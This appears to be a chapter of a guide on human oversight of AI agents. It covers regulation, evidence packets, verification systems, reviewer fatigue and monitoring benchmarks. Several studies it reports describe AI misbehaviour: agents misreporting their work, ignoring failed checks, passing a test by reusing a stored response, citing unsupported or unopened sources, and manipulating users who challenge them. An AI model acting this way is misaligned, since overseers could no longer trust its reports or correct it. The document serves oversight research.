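Approving a type of action is quicker than approving each action, but riskier. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which lets users give lasting approval to a command. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that fetches a page of documentation. A later command fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval if its monitoring flags the new command as suspicious. Limiting approval to the exact text of the original command would catch the change without having to assess whether it was suspicious, but the developer would get more approval requests.

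### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

An organisation's legal obligations here depend on its field and on what the output is for. The EU AI Act's human oversight rules apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also include AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

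A count of late payments prepared for a board almost certainly falls outside both groups. An agent that used the same records to decide which individual customers deserve credit would probably fall inside one of them, because the Act treats AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

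Article 14 governs how the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, must design that system. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

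The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could well include time and access to sources, though the article doesn't say so, and it doesn't list independence as a requirement. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Apart from the biometric rule, neither article requires a person to approve each output or specifies what a record of approval should contain, so a deployer could comply with both and still have no gate of the kind described here.

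These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because technical standards were late. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, and some replacements may count as significant changes, so it would be unwise to rely on the exemption for long.

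The US Food and Drug Administration has had a much more exact rule about signatures since 1997. The rule, 21 CFR Part 11 (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997), binds companies that keep electronic records under the agency's regulations, such as drug manufacturers, whether or not they use AI. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The company must link the signature to the record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means. The company must also verify a person's identity before assigning them a signature, and no one else may ever use that signature.

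Most of Calder's approval record follows this model, although Part 11 doesn't apply to a report on late payments. Stating what a signature means is particularly useful, because "I wrote this" and "I checked this" are different assurances. But the rule is mainly about whether a signature and a record are genuine, so a company could have valid signatures from people who barely read what they signed.

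Singapore's framework is guidance, as the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) describes it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It is the only one of these texts written for agents. IMDA's list of actions that need approval is much like the one in the Australian report by Reid and colleagues, but IMDA's framework says users may add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

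IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short and avoid long logs needs some care. Reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved unsafe requests most often when they saw only a short description, so a short request helps only if it includes the relevant facts.

IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, since a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. It may equally indicate a good agent. If 5% of reports are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of those, they would reject about 3% of the reports they see. Such a reviewer has a 40% chance of rejecting nothing in 30 reports, but only about a 5% chance of rejecting nothing in 100. A manager who judged reviewers after the first month would therefore wrongly suspect many careful ones of rubber-stamping.

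### Who takes the blame

Recording a reviewer's name also makes that person easy to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. Naito summarises the idea as a person in an automated system who absorbs responsibility without having meaningful control. If Calder had received only the report's main sentence and six minutes to approve it, she would probably have approved the 3.75% fall, and anyone investigating the error later would have found that she had signed off on it.

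Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues more broadly against relying on reviewers. He examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. According to Green, most research finds that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work gives agencies false confidence to adopt faulty algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

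Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

Green's argument is about human judgement when an algorithm produces a prediction or decision, as when a judge considers a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The judge can't look up what the defendant will do, but Calder can open the payments table and count the months, so the research behind Green's first objection may be too pessimistic about her kind of review. Still, people don't always check when they can, as the invented football match in the West Midlands police report showed.

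*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) accepts much of this diagnosis and adds that long use of AI weakens the attention and skill that oversight needs. It recommends designing the work around the reviewer. Developers can build in deliberate pauses and make the agent's actions easier to follow. Employers can rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and have them keep using their own skills. Calder might, for instance, build one annual total by hand each month.

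Their position paper bases its proposals on decades of research into automation rather than on a trial of the whole package. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues tests more directly whether design matters. The best screen more than halved approvals of unsafe requests, which is evidence against the view that oversight is hopeless. But volunteers using it still approved about one unsafe request in four, and a tired employee three months into the job may do no better.

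Green's demand for evidence is therefore fair, and an organisation can meet it by planting known errors in trial reports and counting how many its reviewers find (a later section covers the method). If they find too few to justify the review, the organisation has to improve the evidence packet or stop using the agent for board figures, because continuing to collect signatures would create the false security that Green describes.

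Testing doesn't settle who is responsible for the errors that remain. Part 11 requires written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their signatures. An organisation can extend those policies to the managers who decide how many reports a reviewer gets and what material comes with them. If the approval record also includes the time allowed for the review, an investigator can tell whether Calder had a fair chance of seeing a gap she missed.

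## Assembling the evidence a reviewer needs

Ruth Calder found the missing month in a single review because the late-payments report came with a count for each month. Without those counts, she would have had to find the agent's query, work out which tables it joined and run it again. An evidence packet, assembled before the review starts, links each claim to the material behind it so that the reviewer doesn't have to find or reproduce that material.

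### Building the packet

The first step is to split the output into claims that can be right or wrong on their own. "Late payments fell by 3.75% this year, from 12,000 to 11,550" contains three: last year's total, this year's total and the change between them. It also depends on an unstated claim that both totals cover twelve months, which is wrong in this case. Unstated claims like this belong in the packet too.

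A language model can split a report into claims, but it will miss some. When Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *DEER*, the setting they adopted recovered about 91% of the claims that experts had marked. Nobody checks a claim the model misses, so the reviewer should also get the full report with the extracted claims highlighted, which makes skipped sentences easy to spot.

Many sentences have no citation of their own because an earlier citation covers them. In an example from Han and colleagues, a report cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%, then attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductors without citing anything. Their software traces the second sentence back to the first and checks it against the same source. The earlier citation counts only if that source also supports the explanation. A factual sentence with no source anywhere in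 the report should go into the packet marked as unsupported.

Each claim then needs a source locator, a pointer exact enough to reopen the supporting passage, row or line of code. "The payments database" is too vague, while a table name with the filter that the agent applied will do. The packet also needs a saved copy of what the agent saw, because web pages change and the payments table will have new rows by next week. (Storing the whole run is a larger job, which a later section covers.)

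To check a number, the reviewer needs the query or code that produced it. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes data-journalism articles and links nearly every sentence and chart to a line of code or a web address. A model from another company could trace 93% of the claims in these articles to their evidence, compared with 25% in articles by journalists, who rarely publish their code. Lin and colleagues stress that these percentages measure whether a claim can be traced, not whether it is true. The 3.75% fall, for example, can be traced to a query that runs and returns 11,550.

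Of the 53 readers in the same study, 66% found the links helpful and 25% found them distracting, mainly because some claims led to several scripts and sources at once. So a packet should probably open with the few claims that a decision depends on and keep the rest one click away. The next section discusses whether reviewers use the packet well.

In the rest of the packet, the agent states how much of each source it read, which choices it made and what nobody has verified. Agents seldom volunteer this information. When Han and colleagues scored AI research systems on expert reports, scope was one of the weakest areas because the reports often didn't specify what they covered, left out or assumed. The organisation therefore has to ask for these statements explicitly, with a field for each.

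### Citations that do not support their claims

The links in a review packet can all work even when the sources don't support its claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions that needed many sources. For the 11 closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the sources supported the specific facts cited to them in 39% to 77% of citations, depending on the model.

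More searching made the citations less reliable. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links were as good as before. A language model did the fact-checking and counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Newer models have also overtaken all of these. Even as the percentages change, models will probably still cite relevant sources that don't support their claims, and a reviewer who only clicks the links won't notice.

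*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, distinguishes citations that partly support a claim from those that don't support it at all. Three open-weight models produced 4,649 citations to papers and trials that exist. Of these, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%. Wrong citations had no detectable association with how well grounded the rest of the answer was, so a reviewer can't infer from a careful-looking answer that its citations are sound.

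*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that grades research reports, has useful rules for such cases. Its checker classes each citation as supported, partial, contradicted or insufficient, and must preserve every date, condition and denominator in the claim. It grades the fact and the citation separately, so a true sentence passes on the fact but fails on the citation if the cited page doesn't support it. Other sources can't repair a bad citation. Reviewers are often tempted to let such sentences through, even though the next person to use the report will follow the citation, as anyone checking Deloitte's reference to the Carney article would have done.

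Some of these faults arise when agents hand work to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems in which some agents search, others take notes and an orchestrator writes the final report. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences, while the agent in Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

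The orchestrator introduced about 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Roughly three in ten of these were unsupported statements, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The researchers then told the orchestrator not to use uncited material and gave it excerpts from the sources instead of other agents' notes. These two changes took little effort and raised the share of supported claims modestly, by about five percentage points. This result suggests collecting the reviewer's evidence while the agent has each source open, because evidence reconstructed from the finished report will lack whatever the notes left out.

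An agent can also cite a source it has never opened. Ouilhet Olmos, a designer, found this in Alicia, a personal agent he had built to work with his own notes. Alicia had read one of its earlier summaries, which linked courage to vulnerability and credited the idea to a note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Alicia repeated the idea and cited the note. The note contained only the book's details and one broad remark about feeling, and didn't mention courage.

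*The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes a pilot in which a reviewer classed 20 of 33 citations as relayed in this way. The reviewer inspected the credited source for 15 of the 20 and found full support in 2, partial support in 7 and none in 6. Opening the source did not guarantee support either, because 5 of the 12 direct citations lacked it in the excerpt supplied.

The pilot used one reviewer, one person's archive and a small model, so it can't show how common relayed citations are. But they could easily occur in ordinary analysis, for instance when an agent reads a consultancy's summary of official statistics and cites the statistics office. Ouilhet Olmos proposes recording, for every claim, which document supplied it, which source that document credits, whether the agent opened the credited source and how many steps lie between them. Counting citations can't replace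 this record: in one reply Alicia openly named the summary it had used, and the automated count scored that reply zero.

### Checking one claim at a time

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks claims against their sources one by one. The system, Sauron, judges whether an agent has met a list of written criteria. An investigating model looks for evidence in the files the agent left and in the log of its actions. A separate verifier must check each piece of evidence before the investigating model can rely on it.

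The investigator submits each finding as a unit with three parts, written *a* = (*x*, *t*, *ℓ*), where *x* is the claim, *t* the type of evidence and *ℓ* the source locator. In one example, an agent had to update a savings report. The claim is that the stored savings goal is $20,000, the type is a match with a stored value, and the locator is the exact field in the budget file. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

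1. It uses the locator to fetch the content again from the original source. If it can't, it rejects the unit. The claim that the agent had emailed the report failed at this point.
2. If the claim is about an exact value, ordinary software compares it with the stored value.
3. If the claim is an interpretation, such as the reason for a month's overspending, it goes to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited content. The instructions are to reject added facts, unsupported causes and words like "always" that the source can't justify.
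4. It stores every unit, including the rejected ones with the reason for rejection. A revised claim gets a new number, so the earlier attempt remains on record.

A criterion passes only if the verified units are enough to establish it. In the savings example, two verified units show an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved. Both units are correct, and together they show that the report is wrong.

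Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron's judgements with human judgements on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. Sauron scored 0.96 on F1, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best of four rival systems scored 0.92. Checking cost about 12 cents per criterion. In a second test with planted faults, Sauron caught 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Two rivals that received the agent's complete log caught 74% and 84% and raised more false alarms, so access to all the evidence did not ensure accurate checking.

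However, Sauron's advantage depends more on access to the log of actions than on the verifier. In a smaller test, removing the log lowered F1 by 0.15, while switching off claim verification lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. An organisation on a small budget should therefore first make sure that the checker can see what the agent did. These tests all used a single agent on personal-assistant work, but Sauron also beat two rivals, at a higher cost, on a benchmark of real errors that other models made in software and research tasks. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text an agent writes to sway the verifier could still mislead it.

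For the late-payments report, the method would accept the claim that the query returned 11,550, because that is the stored result. It would also accept the calculation of the 3.75% fall. Both claims are correct, but the query is flawed. The method can expose the error only if someone also submits the claim that the total covers the whole year, with a particular kind of evidence.

### Complete lists and previews

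When an agent looks at a table, it usually sees a preview of a few rows, so a value missing from the preview may be further down. Only a complete list can show that a value is absent. The packet therefore has to state whether the agent saw a preview or a complete list.

RADAR, a system Yan and colleagues built to reduce silent errors, applies this rule while the agent works. Suppose the agent queries for rows where the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The query would run but return no rows. If RADAR has a complete list of the column's values, it rejects the query and shows the agent the actual values. If it has only a preview, it lets the query run. To check that a list is complete, RADAR counts the distinct values in the column and confirms that the list has exactly that many, with no repeats.

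Sauron treats absence in the same way. A search that finds nothing, or a truncated view, proves nothing about the material outside it. For a criterion that uses "all", "every" or "none", the evidence has to cover every case.

The missing month is a coverage error too. The packet below is for this year's total as the agent first calculated it.

| Part of the packet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Customers paid late 11,550 times this year |
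| Source locators | Payments table, late payments dated this year; month table, all rows |
| Saved copy | Both tables as they stood when the query ran |
| Query | Inner join of the two tables, followed by a count |
| Coverage | 11 monthly rows in the result, 12 months in the calendar; 12,600 late payments before the join, 11,550 after it |
| Choices | Annual totals instead of monthly averages; reporting month from the second table instead of payment date |
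| Not verified | Whether the month table covers the full year |

The coverage entry shows the error in two ways. The result has eleven monthly rows instead of twelve, and the join dropped 1,050 payments, about one month's worth. The same entry for last year would show all twelve months, with 12,000 payments both before and after the join. Calder can see without using SQL that the two years aren't comparable.

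The expected number of months has to come from the calendar. If the software took it from the second table, the expected and actual counts would both be eleven, and it would report that nothing was missing. For the same reason, the count before the join should use the payments table's own dates.

Such checks helped RADAR reduce silent errors across the 1,054 benchmark tasks to 289, compared with 405 for DS-STAR running on the same model. Those 289 errors made up 28.1% of the answers RADAR delivered. Wrong transformations, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers. Errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, and made up more than half of RADAR's remaining silent errors. Although software can establish that a column doesn't contain "United States", it can't determine whether the manager meant the calendar year or the financial year.

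Yan and colleagues also tested the system with each half removed in turn. Removing the runtime checks raised silent errors from 289 to 377. The other half explores the sources and records where each piece of content came from and how much of it the agent saw, and the runtime checks rely on this record. Removing that half raised silent errors to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR made.

Even the full system might miss the late-payments error. One of its diagnostics examines joins that return no rows, and a join that keeps eleven months out of twelve wouldn't trigger it. In the benchmark case where an inner join dropped a year, the gap was discovered because the agent inspected its own result and RADAR had recorded what it saw. An organisation that relies on annual totals should add a rule that every join reports the rows it dropped.

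The agent may find the gap and still report the fall. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on industrial analyses in which an early check determines whether a later step is valid. For example, an analysis of a gauge's readings is worthless if the gauge proves unreliable. The models correctly continued 92% of the time when the check passed, but correctly stopped or changed course only 19% of the time when it failed. In 174 of these errors, the model accurately reported the failed check and then ran the analysis that the check had ruled out.

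Running a forbidden analysis does little harm if the report leaves it out, but expert reviewers who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47% of the failed checks the agents reached led to a report that acted on invalid evidence (interval 31% to 61%). Telling the models they were allowed to stop helped some of them, but 12 of the 13 still made the right decision less than half the time. A failed coverage check should therefore block the output at the gate, or at least appear at the top of the packet, above the finding it undermines.

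### Finding the choices that matter

The late-payments agent made two choices that mattered, the join and the use of annual totals. A longer run may contain hundreds of choices, most of them trivial, and the reviewer needs to see the few that could change the answer. A second model could read the run and pick those out.

AgentMonBench, a benchmark by Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, measures how well models do this for software work. It has three sets of 100 examples:

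- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete several requirements from a task's instructions. The monitor has to find behaviour in the finished code that the remaining instructions never specified, such as how to score an unanswered question.
- In SilentSwap, the instructions stay intact but the researchers make five changes to the code that existing tests don't catch. One example replaces an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of meaning, which changes what the resulting score measures.
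- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision.

The researchers also tested software that organises the material without using a language model. It groups related requests, actions and results into a graph and links each item to its original source. The monitor reads views of this graph instead of the raw log or code. The table gives scores out of 1 for how well the monitors' findings matched the reference answers.

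| Set | Average of eight models, raw material | Average with the graph | Best model with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The graph helps a little in most cases, and it also helps in long sessions, where monitors most often lose track. In the longest third of the FeedbackTrace sessions, three of the models found at least one of the right pieces of evidence 42% of the time from the raw log and 53% of the time with the graph. But even the best-scoring monitors miss many important decisions, so a reviewer shouldn't conclude that a choice missing from a monitor's list was never made.

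Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to the coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a new method had beaten the old one, but its settings had been searched more extensively, so the gain couldn't be credited to the method alone. In another, a connection test had passed by reusing a stored response without contacting the live service. Codex disclosed none of the five problems on its own and all five with the added review. Five selected cases are only an illustration, but the problems are similar to those that arise in analytic work.

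The software that runs the queries can record any choice that an organisation can name in advance. As the agent works, it can log every join with its row counts, every filter, every dropped record and every date range. A monitor is then needed only for choices that nobody anticipated.

### The rules for intelligence analysts

US intelligence agencies have long faced a similar problem with human analysts, whose readers act on a judgement without seeing the reports behind it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules in two directives, both revised in January 2015: Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*.

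Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the reporting on which their judgements depend and to describe what affects the quality of a source, such as its access to the facts or possible bias. The directives also encourage a source summary statement, which briefly assesses the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and identifies those that matter most to the main judgements. A packet could usefully include a similar statement, so that a reviewer can see, for example, that eighteen of the twenty claims to be checked rest on the same table.

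Directive 203 requires analysts to explain their uncertainty and to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. In the late-payments report, a sentence like this would probably prompt readers to open the table: "This assumes that the month table covers all twelve months; if it doesn't, this year's total is too low and the fall may be a rise."

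Intelligence readers often aren't allowed to see the original source, so they have to rely on a description of it. Calder can open the payments table, so an exact locator is more useful to her than a description of the table's quality. The directives also depend on analysts knowing what they have assumed. An agent that has never considered whether the month table is complete won't list that as an assumption, however firmly it is told to state its assumptions.

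### When the agent picks its own evidence

An agent that assembles the packet for its own report will tend to include the evidence that led it to its answer, even if it has no intent to deceive. The late-payments agent assumed the month table was complete, so it would have supplied the query, the two totals and the calculation, and a verifier would have found all of them accurate. It would not have included the monthly counts because it saw no reason to produce them.

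A second model doesn't solve this if it only checks what the first one submits. Sauron avoids the problem because people write the criteria and the investigator must find evidence for each one, whatever the agent chose to report. An organisation can do the same by specifying in advance what the packet must contain for each type of output. For an annual total, it might require monthly counts, the number of months in the calendar, and the rows before and after every join. Software outside the agent should run these queries and write the results directly into the packet.

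The packet should also list the sources the agent opened but didn't cite, since a document that contradicts the finding is likely to be among them. That list has to come from the log of tool calls, because the agent may forget or leave out what it didn't use. (A later section covers whether the log can be trusted.) The packet should include rejected claims too, since they may also point to evidence against the finding. If the agent tried three times to show that the year was complete and succeeded only after rewording the claim, Calder should see all three attempts.

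A template covers only the faults that its author has thought of, so someone has to add a line whenever a reviewer or reader finds a new kind of error, and the reviewer needs permission to open tables that the packet doesn't mention. A stricter checker will also reject some good work. Sauron's verdicts differed from the human judgements on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and in 48 of those cases it had applied the criterion more strictly than people did. A few unnecessary queries are acceptable for a board paper, but the same strictness on a dashboard that updates every hour might leave reviewers clearing false alarms all day. The template for each tier should therefore include only the checks whose failure would justify holding the output back.

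## Carrying out the review and measuring what it catches

Ruth Calder has 20 minutes and the evidence packet for the first version of the late-payments report, including its list of eleven months. That is enough to find the error, but reviewers in experiments have often let through errors they had the means to catch. An organisation should therefore give its reviewers a procedure and then measure how many errors they catch.

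### Six steps for one output

The steps below suit any figure or finding that someone else will rely on. The minutes are only a suggestion.

| Step | What Calder does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| State an expectation | Before opening the report, writes that she expects about 12,500 late payments this year, slightly more than last year | 1 |
| Reopen the sources | Follows the locators for the main claims to both tables | 6 |
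| Recompute one number | Counts this year's late payments straight from the payments table and gets 12,600 | 5 |
| Compare row counts | Sees 12,600 late payments before the join and 11,550 after it | 2 |
| Ask what is missing | Looks for absent periods, customers, sources and alternative methods | 4 |
| Decide | Asks for changes and writes down why | 2 |

Recomputing the total, comparing the row counts or asking what is missing would each expose the error. Comparing the total with the written expectation would at least raise doubt, because 11,550 is nearly a month's payments below it. Reopening the sources would not be enough, since both tables exist and the query does return 11,550.

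The evidence for these steps is uneven, and some of it comes from AI reviewers rather than people. Research on human judgement supports the first step. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises it as showing that people over-rely on AI less often when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this initial decision also leaves a record for auditors, though users may dislike systems that require it. Calder can't work out an annual total in her head, so her rough expectation may help less than a full decision would.

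Reviewers must be able to reopen a source quickly. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of an AI's answer can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task oneself. The agent's own account of its work doesn't count as a source. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe a participant whose web agent was ordering a pizza and side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two.

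Questioning the agent is also a poor substitute. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the consultants challenged a model's analysis, it responded with more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study, concludes in an article from MIT Sloan that this compromises the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture". That seems too strong for a reviewer who settles doubts by checking the payments table rather than asking the agent.

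A test of AI reviewers offers some support for reopening sources and recomputing numbers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and gave the papers to twelve AI systems. In the astrophysics papers, the only system that had to retrieve and read the cited works found 47% of the planted citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. The advantage disappeared in machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to know the literature already. No model already knows an organisation's payments table, so the astrophysics result is probably the better guide.

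In the same papers, the model Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could also run code, though the margins of error overlap. Calder has to recompute the total in a different way from the agent, or she will repeat its error.

The evidence for comparing row counts consists of examples. In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested two of Amazon's supply-chain analysis agents and found a fault that made a whole class of queries return no rows. Human spot checks had missed it because the SQL was valid. A row count beside each result would have shown zero for those queries.

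An analysis can also be free of mistakes and still depend on a choice the reader never sees. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing personas studied the same four questions and reached different conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then rated 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. In 31 of the 40, two of the three reviewers found no major error. So Calder should also ask what another reasonable method would have given. Using monthly averages, for example, would have given a 5% rise instead of the 3.75% fall.

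The last step needs discipline because people often see a problem and do nothing about it. *MUSE* (2026) tested an interface that warns users about an agent's likely mistakes in data science. Of the mistakes it detected, 56% were unverified assumptions about what the data's tables and columns mean, yet warnings about interpreting the data led to only two revisions and one question from users. Assuming that the month table is complete is a mistake of this kind. Calder should therefore list each doubt, record what settled it, and not approve the report until every doubt has an answer.

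### What professionals let through

The controlled studies of professionals who use language models come mainly from medicine. In a simulated exercise, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

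Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

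The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the model. The scores average all six cases, so flawed advice probably lowered scores by more than 14 points in the three cases where it appeared.

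Experience seems to give reviewers partial protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The experiment used simulated AI suggestions, not a language model. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. An agent that is usually right builds trust in much the same way.

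The closest evidence on analytic work comes from Zhang and colleagues. One expert for each of the two Amazon agents labelled 36 test cases, and colleagues cross-checked the ambiguous ones. AI evaluators later flagged nine failures that the experts had passed, and on a second look the experts agreed that all nine were failures.

In five of these cases the agent had filtered a large table by the wrong partition (a section of the table). The SQL was valid and the results happened to be correct, so the expert saw nothing wrong. In the other four, the agent misread the direction of a calibration measure and called its forecasts "well-calibrated" when the data showed a systematic bias. The expert wasn't familiar with the measure and accepted the agent's reading.

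Zhang and colleagues report a miss rate of 12.5%, or nine of 72 cases. But only 33 of the 72 cases contained a failure, so the experts may have missed something in as many as 27% of the faulty cases. That figure still excludes any failure that both the experts and the AI evaluators missed. Calder could have caught the partition error by checking the query against the table's rules, but to catch the calibration error she would have needed to know the measure or look it up.

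### Approval fatigue

Reviewers also get worse as requests accumulate. A large recent measurement comes from the AI company Anthropic. In August 2026, it changed the default on several subscription plans for its coding agent, Claude Code, from having users approve actions one by one to having an automated classifier block risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test comparing the two methods.

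Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

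Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The decline is still consistent with the usual account of fatigue. An organisation can allow for fatigue by scheduling the highest-risk reports at the start of the reviewer's day.

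In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Plans come up less often and give the user more to disagree with. Some of the rejections probably come from users who have changed their minds about what they want, so the 39% does not measure errors caught.

These results concern coding commands, and Anthropic published them to justify a product change. The testers had nothing of their own at risk. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which suits a classifier that evaluates actions by what they would do. That classifier could not detect a month missing from the result of a valid inner join, so the 89% doesn't apply to analytic work.

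Anthropic's earlier engineering page *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also says the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August test measured how people behave when clicking through prompts, and a reviewer with a packet and 20 minutes should do better than 13.6%.

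### AI systems as second readers

An organisation can also have a second AI system read the output. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test how many such systems catch. The best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All of them together caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, so the gain came from combining different systems.

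The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions. A deleted sentence leaves no inconsistency to notice, whereas a wrong number may conflict with other numbers in the paper. The missing month is also an omission, so a fixed check of the months against the calendar is safer than relying on a second reader to notice it.

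Pooling also creates work, because a person would have to sort through all the comments. The eleven systems that Litvak ranks made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, or about 360 a paper, and many were presumably duplicates. Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms, and the papers had real flaws of their own for the systems to find.

Models differ widely in how many errors they catch. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request to referee the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37%. Most of the twelve systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Newer models will have different rates, so an organisation should test the model and instructions it intends to use on its own kind of report.

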